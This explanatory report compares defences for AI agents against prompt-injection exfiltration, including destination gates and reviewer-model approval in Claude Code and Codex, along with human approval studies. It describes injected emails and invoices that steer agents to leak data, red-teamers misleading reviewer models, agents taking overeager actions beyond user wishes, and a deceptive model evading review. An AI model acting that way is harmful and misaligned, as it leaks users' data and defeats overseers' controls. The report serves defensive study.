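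Recognising a malicious message can be very hard. OpenAI describes an attack email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It claimed that the reader's AI assistant had full authority to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In tests with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time. OpenAI says that filters which classify incoming text as malicious or normal don't usually catch such messages, because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. The company says that most attempts to extract a secret from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url is meant for the cases where it doesn't. It gives no success rate for Safe Url.

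Asking the user to approve the data works better than asking her to approve a domain. She can tell whether she wants an employee's home address to leave the company, even if she has never heard of the site.

But an agent doing legitimate work also sends out information it has learned, and the quarterly summary consists almost entirely of such information. If a gate required the owner to confirm every such transmission, she would have to approve the email she had just requested. A gate can avoid this extra confirmation if it can compare the email with her request.

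### Destinations taken from the user's request

A task-derived destination is one the gate permits because the user's request names or implies it, not because it is on a fixed list. In the strictest version, the owner's request lets the agent email the accountant until the task is over. The gate blocks email to everyone else, including her suppliers, staff and bank. This closes the gap that let deceived agents in Yu and colleagues' test pay known but wrong parties.

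Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, built a gate of this kind by treating the agent's session as a database. In the shopping tasks they describe in detail, a language model first copies the values that matter from the user's request, such as recipients, account numbers, web addresses and amounts, exactly as they are spelled. A model then writes rules that compare those values with the fields of each tool. For email, the basic rule is that the recipient must exactly match the one named in the request.

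When the agent calls its email tool, the software holds the call, compares the two and sends the email only if they match. Otherwise, it refuses the call, reports which rule failed and lets the agent try again. The rules are set before the agent opens its first document, so a line in an invoice can't change them.

### Tracking where a value came from

A gate can also trace where a destination came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that records each message, tool call and result in a session as a point in a graph, with links from whatever may have influenced it. Once the agent has read an untrusted document, FORGE marks everything that may depend on that document as tainted.

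The simplest rule on such a graph blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. In five trials by Palumbo and colleagues, no attack succeeded against an agent under this rule, while all five succeeded against an agent that had only a written instruction not to leak data. But the harmless task in that test was to send an internal report to a colleague, which could never trigger the rule. The owner's email to her accountant would trigger it, because her agent has read outsiders' invoices, the summary is confidential and the accountant works for another firm. The rule would therefore block that email as well as one to the planted address.

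FORGE's finer policy looks at each destination separately. A destination is *anchored* if it appears in the user's request or in a record of known destinations that the operator maintains. For a tainted action $a$ that sends something out, the rule is

$$\text{deny } a \text{ if some destination } v \text{ of } a \text{ is not anchored.}$$

Suppose this rule governs the owner's agent, and her firm's contact records contain the accountant's address. The agent reads the invoices, so its later actions are tainted. When it tries to email the summary to the accountant, FORGE finds the address in the contact records, so the destination rule doesn't block the email. The agent then tries to send the summary to the address planted in the invoice. FORGE blocks this email because the address is in neither the owner's request nor the records. The agent's reason for sending it doesn't affect the result,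 however convincing it is.

The same rule would let the summary go to any other firm in the contact records. It is weaker in this respect than a rule that permits only the recipient named in the request, and closer to a fixed list.

FORGE also refuses a tainted call if the agent leaves the tool's destination field empty, because an empty field would otherwise pass the destination check. It allows actions such as deleting or cancelling something only if the user asked for that kind of effect. It allows a web address that the user never mentioned only if the user has authorised browsing and the address contains no data from the session. This last rule has much the same purpose as OpenAI's check, but it examines the contents of the address and needs no index of the public web.

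*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sorts the origins of values into six classes. The user may state a value explicitly, or it may come from a trusted document that belongs to the task or from the task's context. It may also be injected by an outsider, invented by the model, or of unknown origin. A language model assigns the class and labels the value's role, such as payee or meeting participant. Ordinary code then applies rules to these labels and denies an action whose target comes from injected text. It can also require approval when the agent has invented a value, or escalate when a tool supplied a target that is only weakly linked to the task.

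Before deployment, a program called a solver searches for any combination of labels under which the rules would allow something that a stated security requirement forbids. If it finds none, the rules meet that requirement for every combination the system can represent. The proof doesn't cover whether the labels are correct. If the language model labels the address in the invoice as part of a trusted task document, the code will apply the verified rules to a false label.

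### What the tests found

Palumbo and colleagues ran the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o in five rounds, each with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In the runs below, the software repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which makes attacks succeed less often even without a gate. One alternative they compared has a language model read the request and choose which tools the agent may use. Another, FIDES, labels the agent's whole context and refuses consequential actions once that context contains untrusted text.

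| AgentDojo with GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 14.1% | 72.5% | 83.7% |
| Tools chosen by a model | 3.1% | 69.5% | 73.4% |
| FIDES, whole context | 0.6% | 34.4% | 33.2% |
| FORGE, each argument | 0.9% | 63.8% | 62.5% |

Tracking each argument separately preserved almost twice as much work as labelling the whole context, with about the same security, but it still lowered ordinary task completion by 21 percentage points. Without the repeated request, attack success fell from 25.2 to 1.7 per cent, and completion with no attack fell from 79.0 to 57.3 per cent. The model-chosen tool list lost only half as much ordinary work as FORGE, so its 3.1 per cent attack success rate might be acceptable for an agent that can do little damage.

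FORGE's remaining failures weren't really failures of the gate. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts them, even if the gate blocks every harmful call. After Palumbo and colleagues removed those cases, 10 successes remained in 4,745 attacked runs. In all ten, text planted in the agent's material got the attacker's hotel into the agent's answer to the user, which is not an outbound action.

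Zhang and colleagues also used AgentDyn, a harder benchmark with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. In many of them, the agent has to take a legitimate target from outside material that may also contain hostile instructions. The table shows results without and with the gate.

| AgentDyn, by agent model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
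|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 58.6% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6% → 0.4% | 62.5% → 54.6% | 65.0% → 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 72.9% → 51.1% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1% → 0.7% | 41.4% → 34.3% | 46.7% → 43.3% |

On AgentDojo, between 3.1 and 6.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without ActGov, and none succeeded with it. ActGov also lowered the task completion rate when there was no attack, by 4 to 14 percentage points depending on the model.

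The AgentDyn test set has 280 attacked runs. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, only about 24 attacks succeeded without the gate, so it had little to prevent. The gate cut successful attacks to about 2, but it also cut completed tasks from about 204 to 143. Losing about 61 completed tasks to prevent about 22 attacks may be worth it for an agent that can move money, but probably isn't for one that files calendar entries.

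These results also depend on rules fitted to the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues had a model write and revise the rules over ten rounds, with human review, using half of the attack cases, and tested them on the other half. When they applied the rules to a different benchmark, no attack succeeded, but the agent failed most ordinary tasks. With rules from AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 10 per cent of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, against 60 per cent with rules made for AgentDyn and 77 per cent with no gate. With rules from AgentDyn, it completed 22 per cent of AgentDojo's, against 88 per cent with no gate. A company that gave its agent new tools could expect to rewrite much of its policy.

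More surprisingly, Summers and colleagues report that their gate improved task completion. Across five open-weight models on AgentDyn, it cut attack success by an average of 40.9 points and raised completion by 6.5. On AgentDojo's office tasks, attack success fell by 23.7 points and completion rose by 12.7. With Qwen3 235B on AgentDyn, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 61 per cent of tasks.

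Task completion seems to depend on what happens after a refusal. Summers and colleagues compared three versions of the gate on AgentDyn with the same rules, and almost no attack succeeded under any of them. When the gate ended the session at the first violation, completion fell by 36.2 points, so most sessions must have broken a rule at least once. When the gate returned a general message that the agent had violated a policy, completion fell by 10.5 points. Completion rose only when the message explained which rule the agent had broken and pointed to permitted sources, so that an agent that had started to follow a planted instruction could return to its task.

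That gain doesn't show whether the gate reduces task completion in normal use, because the runs all contained attacks. A gate can raise completion in such runs by getting agents back on task after an attacker diverts them. Summers and colleagues don't report completion without attacks, which is where FORGE and ActGov usually lowered it. They mention that one model, Kimi K2.5, completed fewer AgentDojo tasks with the gate because some rules were too strict.

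The size of the security gains can't be compared across the papers. In the tests by Summers and colleagues, attack success on AgentDyn fell by an average of 41 percentage points, so it must have averaged at least 41 per cent without a gate. It was 11 per cent or less for every model that Zhang and colleagues tested, though the agent models were mostly different. All three groups tested their own systems. Palumbo and colleagues used only one standard attack on AgentDojo, and Summers and colleagues used only one on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but an attacker who knew the rules could look for actions they permit.

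### Is a check on the named destination enough?

*Environment Steering* claims that if the trusted request names the destination, a check against that name is the "correct and SUFFICIENT" defence against exfiltration, because private data can't reach an attacker whatever the message contains. This is a design principle from the instructions that Summers and colleagues gave the model that writes the rules, and their experiments don't test it separately. No attacks succeeded on AgentDyn, but there they also used a language model that looks for instructions in what the agent reads, so the result is for the two defences together.

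The claim is logically sound for the field that the gate checks. If the recipient must be the accountant, an email whose only recipient is someone else can't go out. But an email can also have copy and blind-copy recipients, and the same instructions require the model to write a rule for the main recipient field only. They exclude the other two fields because the software can't handle rules on them and would block every email if they were included. Under that rule, a message to the accountant with a copy to a stranger would pass. A cruder gate that refused any message with a copy recipient would be safer here.

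Data may also leave through the browser. When the request names no website, the instructions call for no destination rule on web visits, because following links is a normal part of browsing. They leave suspicious addresses to a separate layer that compares hosts or consults a model. Naming the accountant therefore produces a destination rule for email but not for web visits. OpenAI's public-address check would work well here because it doesn't need the request to name a site.

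The claim also covers only data that reaches an attacker, not the wrong data going to the right party, such as the payroll attached to the accountant's email. Other parts of the same paper show how common that problem is. In one example, a user asks for a patient's health records, and the agent can't find them and returns another patient's instead. In another, an agent publishes a file that contains a secret key at a user's request. The destination is correct in both cases. Summers and colleagues handle them by checking the content, with an exact comparison for the patient's details and a language model for the key. On AgentLeak, the benchmark that contains the patient records, their rules reduced the leak rate by 66.9 points on average.

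A gate that checks every recipient on a channel is enough to keep outsiders from receiving data through that channel, even if the agent is completely deceived. This protection is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the contents of the message are right.

### When the request names nobody

Some tasks need no outside recipient. In one AgentDyn task, the agent has tools for bank transfers and email but is only asked to buy a smart watch. Summers and colleagues tell the rule-writing model to block any such tool that the task doesn't require. The rule requires the recipient to equal a dummy value that matches no real address or account, so every call fails. This is stricter than a fixed list, which would leave the usual contacts available. It also blocks useful steps the user didn't foresee, such as emailing the shop about a delivery problem.

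Other requests refer to a recipient without giving an address. The owner would probably type "my accountant" and expect the agent to know who that is. A rule that required the recipient to match those two words exactly would refuse every address, including the right one. The gate needs a trusted place to look up the phrase, which in FORGE would be the operator's record of known destinations. Somebody has to maintain that record, so this approach still requires some of the upkeep of a fixed list.

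A request can also describe its target by a property, as when a user asks the agent to delete the largest file. Palumbo and colleagues found that checking where the agent got the file name doesn't help here, because the right file and the wrong one appear in the same listing. FORGE works out the answer from the listing and requires the agent's choice to match. It also blocks the action if any other listing in the session gives a different answer, since the agent might have run a search that returned only the attacker's file. This works only for properties that someone has written a rule for. In a few attacked runs without the repeated request, the agent booked an expensive hotel that the attacker wanted. The user had set a price limit and asked for the highest rating, but FORGE had no rule for either.

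### When the recipient appears only in what the agent reads

A new supplier's first invoice is the hard case because the account number appears only in the invoice. A strict comparison with the request would block the payment, as would Yu and colleagues' payee rule.

Summers and colleagues use a different rule for this case. The account number must appear in the kind of document the task calls for, such as a bill the agent has fetched. This stops the agent from paying an account it made up or found elsewhere. But the rule can't distinguish a genuine number from one an attacker has planted in the same bill, so a language model then checks the bill for a planted number. At this step the gate relies on a model to detect deception, which the rest of the design is meant to avoid.

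FORGE would refuse the payment unless the account was already in a trusted record. ActGov could allow it if its labels tied the account number closely enough to the task, and would otherwise escalate it. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many actions their rules referred for approval and how many they denied, so the approvers' workload is unknown.

The accountant's change of firm raises the same difficulty. Suppose the accountant emails her new address to the owner, who tells the agent to send the summary there. An attacker who wanted the summary would write almost the same email. In both cases, the owner has told the agent to use an address from a message in her inbox, and tracing the address to that message doesn't show who wrote it. The owner could find out by phoning the accountant on the number she already has.

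## Who should decide off-list requests: a person or a reviewer model

Much of the case for referring off-list requests to a person is that the owner can phone her accountant to check a new address, which a gate can't do. She also knows what she meant by her instruction and may know things that aren't in her files. If the summary goes to a stranger, she bears the loss.

A reviewer model is a second AI model or classifier that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code asked the developer by default until August 2026, but its default is now to let a model decide.

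### Approval for every instance

NVIDIA's red team wants the person to make a new decision each time an action, such as a network connection, would break the isolation rules, and it calls "allow-once / run-many" inadequate. One problem with a lasting approval is that a person can grant it for a harmless request and it will also cover later, harmful ones. For example, if a developer lets her agent connect to a file-sharing site to download a sample dataset and that approval persists, the agent can later upload her source code to the same site without asking her again.

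NVIDIA relies on narrow allowlists and company-wide blocklists to keep approval requests rare, which works if the lists fit the agent's task. A research assistant that opens 40 new sites a day would still trigger 40 requests, and few people would read the last one as carefully as the first.

### The argument for a reviewer model

Developers of reviewer models doubt that people review requests carefully in practice. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked for approval too often, some people switched to a mode with no enforced restrictions, some wrote very broad permission rules, and some approved commands they didn't fully understand. Anthropic reports similar problems with its own users, and in its study of 1,053 paid testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands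 than its classifier did.

Unlike a person, a reviewer model doesn't tire, and it can answer while the user is asleep or working on something else. Trębacz and colleagues also see a benefit in keeping the reviewer separate from the agent. Training rewards the agent for finishing tasks, so it may treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

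But the reviewer has to infer the user's wishes from a transcript. In Anthropic's tests, this is where it most often went wrong.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic documents a fixed order of checks, and the first one that applies usually determines the outcome.

Auto mode checks the user's own deny, ask and allow rules before it consults the classifier. It suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, since they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

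Claude Code then approves most read-only actions and edits to files in the project folder. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes a two-stage classifier. In the first stage, a model gives a one-word verdict and leans toward blocking. If that verdict is to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before giving a final verdict. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed.

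The classifier reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instruction file. It does not read the agent's explanations, because they could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't read the files and web pages the agent has opened, so instructions planted there can't reach it directly. Planted instructions could still reach it through the instruction file, because a developer may have copied the project, including that file, from a stranger. A separate program scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about text that looks like an injection.

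Suppose a classifier of this kind guarded the owner's email. Its input would include her request to send the summary to her accountant, followed by two attempted emails to different addresses. The line in the invoice couldn't affect its decision about the second email, but the classifier would also lack the contact record that shows which address belongs to the accountant. Anthropic accepts this limitation. If the user never named a particular item, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a search or invented it. FORGE records where the name came from, but it has to track every document the agent reads.

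This description of what the classifier reads applies to requests that Claude Code itself sends. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review the actions. If a server returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies that action.

In September 2026, auto mode also began to handle hosts that the sandbox would otherwise refuse. According to Anthropic's changelog, the agent names the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. An approval opens those hosts for that command only. For example, an agent installing a library can reach the package registry during the installation, but a later command needs a new decision. This follows NVIDIA's rule against persistent approval, except that a model gives the approval.

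### Public, private and trusted destinations

By default, the classifier treats only the project folder and its existing remotes as trusted. A remote is a copy of the project on another machine, usually a code-hosting service, where the developer can push changes. A remote that the agent adds or redirects during the session does not count as trusted. Every other destination counts as external until someone adds it to the trusted list.

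Users and administrators describe trusted domains, storage and code-hosting accounts in ordinary sentences, which the classifier interprets. Anthropic suggests describing them as one would to a new engineer. A written description can cover cases that a list of hostnames would miss, but it is less clear what it allows than with an egress proxy, which checks whether a hostname is on its list.

A push to a familiar service can still leak data if the public can read the repository. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the classifier checks whether the destination of a push or pull request is public, private or trusted. Confidential material may go to a private repository, but the fact that a repository is private is not enough to allow secrets or personal data. Content from a private repository may not go anywhere public.

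The classifier treats a repository as private unless something indicates otherwise, and it doesn't block a push just because it's unclear who can read the repository. This avoids many false alarms, but if the repository is public, the push may expose confidential code.

### Hard denials and the return to manual approval

The classifier applies its rules at four levels. *Hard denials* block an action whatever the user has said. *Soft denials* block it unless there is a *listed exception* or an *explicit request* from the user.

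The built-in hard denial covers exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an external destination. A developer who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own hard denials, but an administrator who writes a new list without the marker that keeps the defaults removes the built-in exfiltration rule.

Soft denials cover actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk and force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history. The user can lift a soft denial by asking for the specific action, as in "force-push this branch", but not with a general request like "clean up the repo". Each approval normally covers one action.

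After a block, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule, and can look for a safer way to continue. After three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. In an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with its other work.

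Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. So most requests that reach a person after repeated blocks are still harmless, though there are far fewer of them than under manual approval.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic's engineering post reports tests of the classifier on three sets of actions: harmless real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, real "overeager" actions in which the agent went beyond what an employee wanted, and exfiltration attempts that Anthropic generated artificially.

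| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls wrongly blocked (10,000 calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Exfiltration attempts missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage avoids about 81 wrongful blocks in every 1,000 harmless calls, but it lets through 39 more of every 1,000 exfiltration attempts. That is probably a good trade for a developer whose agent is rarely attacked. It looks worse for an agent that mostly reads messages from strangers.

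An agent with a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before twenty mistaken blocks returned the session to manual approval. The 17 per cent miss rate is much less certain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated a related request from the user as consent. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

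The post concludes that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. It also warns against using auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

### From option to default

Five months later, Anthropic made auto mode the default. In its 7 August announcement, it compared the classifier with an average user rather than a careful one, and claimed that the classifier matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. This is consistent with the March post if most users aren't careful, but the default also applies to careful users unless they have chosen another setting. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

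The change took effect on 14 August for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through cloud providers could still choose whether to turn it on. On 19 September, Anthropic moved most of those customers' auto mode reviews to its own servers by default and stopped charging for reviews run there. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan and provider, except for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, whose sessions start in manual mode.

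On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company notes that its published data are specific to Claude Code, so the error rates come from coding work and may not hold for an assistant that mostly sends emails and books appointments.

### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. The *Auto-review* documentation describes a second Codex agent that approves or denies requests to cross the sandbox boundary, such as connecting to a blocked site. Actions inside the sandbox run without review.

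| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most shell commands, web requests and outside tools | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages, most tool calls, project instructions | User messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then manual approval | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, then the agent's turn ends |

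OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what a reviewer model should read. OpenAI's reviewer sees tool results and can look up missing facts, so it could check whether an address appears in the user's contacts. That access also exposes it to planted text and to the agent's own account of its actions. When Anthropic gave its classifier the agent's messages and tool results, it performed worse on the overeager cases. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it let fewer dangerous actions through but blocked some that the user had plainly requested.

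OpenAI lets users approve one retry of a specific denied action. The reviewer still examines the retry and may deny it again. The approval does not become a standing permission.

Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than under manual approval. In their illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stay in the sandbox and so need no approval under either system. The reviewer model approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of the denied actions and asks the user about the other three, so the user answers three questions instead of 720.

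On artificial tests, the reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of overeager actions and 99.3 per cent of prompt-injection cases. The second figure covers three kinds of attack: running an outsider's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the denial rate for prompt injection fell to 90.2 per cent. They say that many of the additional misses weren't serious and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. These figures can't show whether OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, because each company used its own cases.

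Trębacz and colleagues also report that red-teamers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. They don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They say it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Apollo Research's synthetic attacks

Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI models for safety problems, spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in auto mode. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier blocked them. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code repository and the handling of sensitive data.

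Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic before the changes. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. If the miss rate on this set also started at 12 per cent, it would have fallen to nearly 8 per cent. The improvement therefore seems to extend to unfamiliar attacks of the same general kind.

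Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks Apollo used. It cautions that they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7 per cent is not an estimate of misses in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates of its own, but it lists questions that developers of such reviewers have yet to settle, including what counts as a user's authorisation and where information may safely go. Better detection of suspicious commands won't answer either question.

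### Trajectory Labs' injection test

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare Claude Code with Codex. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
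|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence of what auto mode adds, because recent Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09 per cent average covers these three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without auto mode, so it could have prevented only those two.

The test's results for Codex give more evidence that a reviewer setup can help than those for the other agent, even though Codex had the less successful record. About 137 of 720 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and 42 succeeded with Auto-review. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, which full access removes.

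The 720 runs repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so zero successes is closer to zero in 72 independent attacks. By a common rule of thumb, the true success rate on new scenarios of the same type could still be up to about 4 per cent. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model, not against auto mode. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser products. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

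Willison (2026), an independent software blogger, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists injection. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported on an attack on auto mode found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claimed it works 80 per cent of the time. In a few runs, the classifier allowed a harmful program to start and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. One researcher's claim about one attack doesn't give a general failure rate, but it suggests that an attacker who studies auto mode can do much better than the attacks in the commissioned test.

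### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleted rows in a company's live database.

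Under manual approval, 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent under auto mode. Anthropic found a lower rate under auto mode at every severity level it tested.

These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, severe harm would occur in 63 of every million manual sessions and 72 of every million auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. Anthropic doesn't publish the flagging rates, so readers can't rule this out.

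Users also chose their own mode, and those who used auto mode before it became the default may have had more experience or given the agent different work. The grading model also had to judge whether a user had requested an action, a judgment the classifier often got wrong. If the two models make similar mistakes, the grader will miss some of the harm that auto mode let through.

The figures are evidence against the assumption that a person's approval makes a session safe, but they can't be used to determine how much of the difference is due to the reviewer.

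### Keeping a person for some actions

Some of auto mode's keenest users still make certain decisions themselves, according to customer interviews on Anthropic's blog (Vorwerck 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, but when the agent reviews a colleague's work for him, he checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. Chad Kunsman of the payroll company Gusto, who said "you're still responsible for what happens," checks each action by hand when he works on production systems.

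Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their reservations deserve more weight than their praise. Two of the three reservations are about messages to other people. The sender's relationship with the recipient matters in those cases, and a reviewer model may have no information about it.

Ask rules require the user's approval even in auto mode, so an administrator can apply one to every push to a shared repository and leave other decisions to the classifier. A rule only works on commands that match it, and Anthropic warns that its sample rule for pushes misses some ways of writing the command. Those pushes go to the classifier instead.

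Before auto mode existed, Zhou had begun building a different combination of model and human review for Nuro. A small model approved routine actions, about 90 per cent of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. The model only had to recognise that a person should look at a sensitive action, not decide whether the action was acceptable.

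## How often people catch a dangerous request

Referring sensitive actions to a person, as Zhou's model did at Nuro, helps only if the person notices dangerous requests. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 people, and most did not notice the danger.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also tested auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

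The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89 per cent.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent of those that appeared early to about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the commands was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

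Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If they had kept blocking commands at the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 instead of 143.

### What a person adds to the model

Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed, so a cautious company might want both checks. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

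| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A gate that ran a command only if both the person and auto mode approved it would have blocked the dangerous command in 943 of 1,053 sessions (89.6 per cent), six more than auto mode alone. Blocking those six required all 1,053 people to answer permission prompts for a whole session.

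People added so little partly because they caught so little, and partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the model. If the two had made their errors independently, the testers would have caught 13.6 per cent of the model's 116 misses:

$$116 \times \frac{143}{1053} \approx 16.$$

They caught 6, a shortfall that would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such studies if the commands were varied. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and the evidence is weaker if it reused a few. Some dangerous commands probably look ordinary to both people and models. Even if their errors were independent, the two together would have blocked only about 953 commands, or 90.5 per cent.

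It matters much more who makes the final decision. If a company let people overrule the model's blocks, and they judged those commands as the testers did, they would approve 800 of the 937. Only the 137 that both the model and the testers blocked would stay blocked, for an overall catch rate of 13 per cent, slightly worse than with no model. A person who knew the model had blocked a command would probably check it more carefully, and would have far fewer requests to review. But Anthropic didn't test that arrangement, although Claude Code returns to human approval after repeated blocks.

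A second check helps most if it fails on different requests from the first. A recipient list blocks unapproved addresses however reasonable the email looks, so it may complement a reviewer model better than a distracted person would.

### How far the result applies

Anthropic designed this test of its own product and hasn't published the commands or said how many harmless prompts the testers refused. The test covered dangerous commands in general, with no separate figure for those that would have sent data or money to an outsider. Developers may recognise a command that deletes a database more readily than an upload to an unfamiliar address, in which case the catch rate for outbound actions would be even lower. The result doesn't show that auto mode is safe either, since, as Willison noted, it would have let through 11 per cent of the commands.

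The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and earlier research on browser warnings suggests that people are more likely to ignore a warning in that position. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of people who meet a security warning while doing an assigned task. In one study, more than 40 per cent of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53 per cent of participants clicked past a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 per cent of those using their own passwords did.

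If real stakes reduced approvals in Anthropic's test by the same proportion, people would have caught about 41 per cent of the dangerous commands. This is a rough guess based on a study of 57 people, but it suggests that the artificial setting could explain much of the low human rate, though people would still have caught fewer commands than the model.

### Approval rates in everyday use

Anthropic also has figures from real users, who have their own projects at stake. It reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts in a March 2026 publication and 97 per cent in an August one. These figures don't establish a rise, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted either, and the users and prompts may have changed in between.

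The 97 per cent approval rate alone can't show that many users click through by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts, and someone who never reads them would approve 100 per cent. Real users refuse about 30 prompts in 1,000, but we can't tell from the rate whether the dangerous one is among them.

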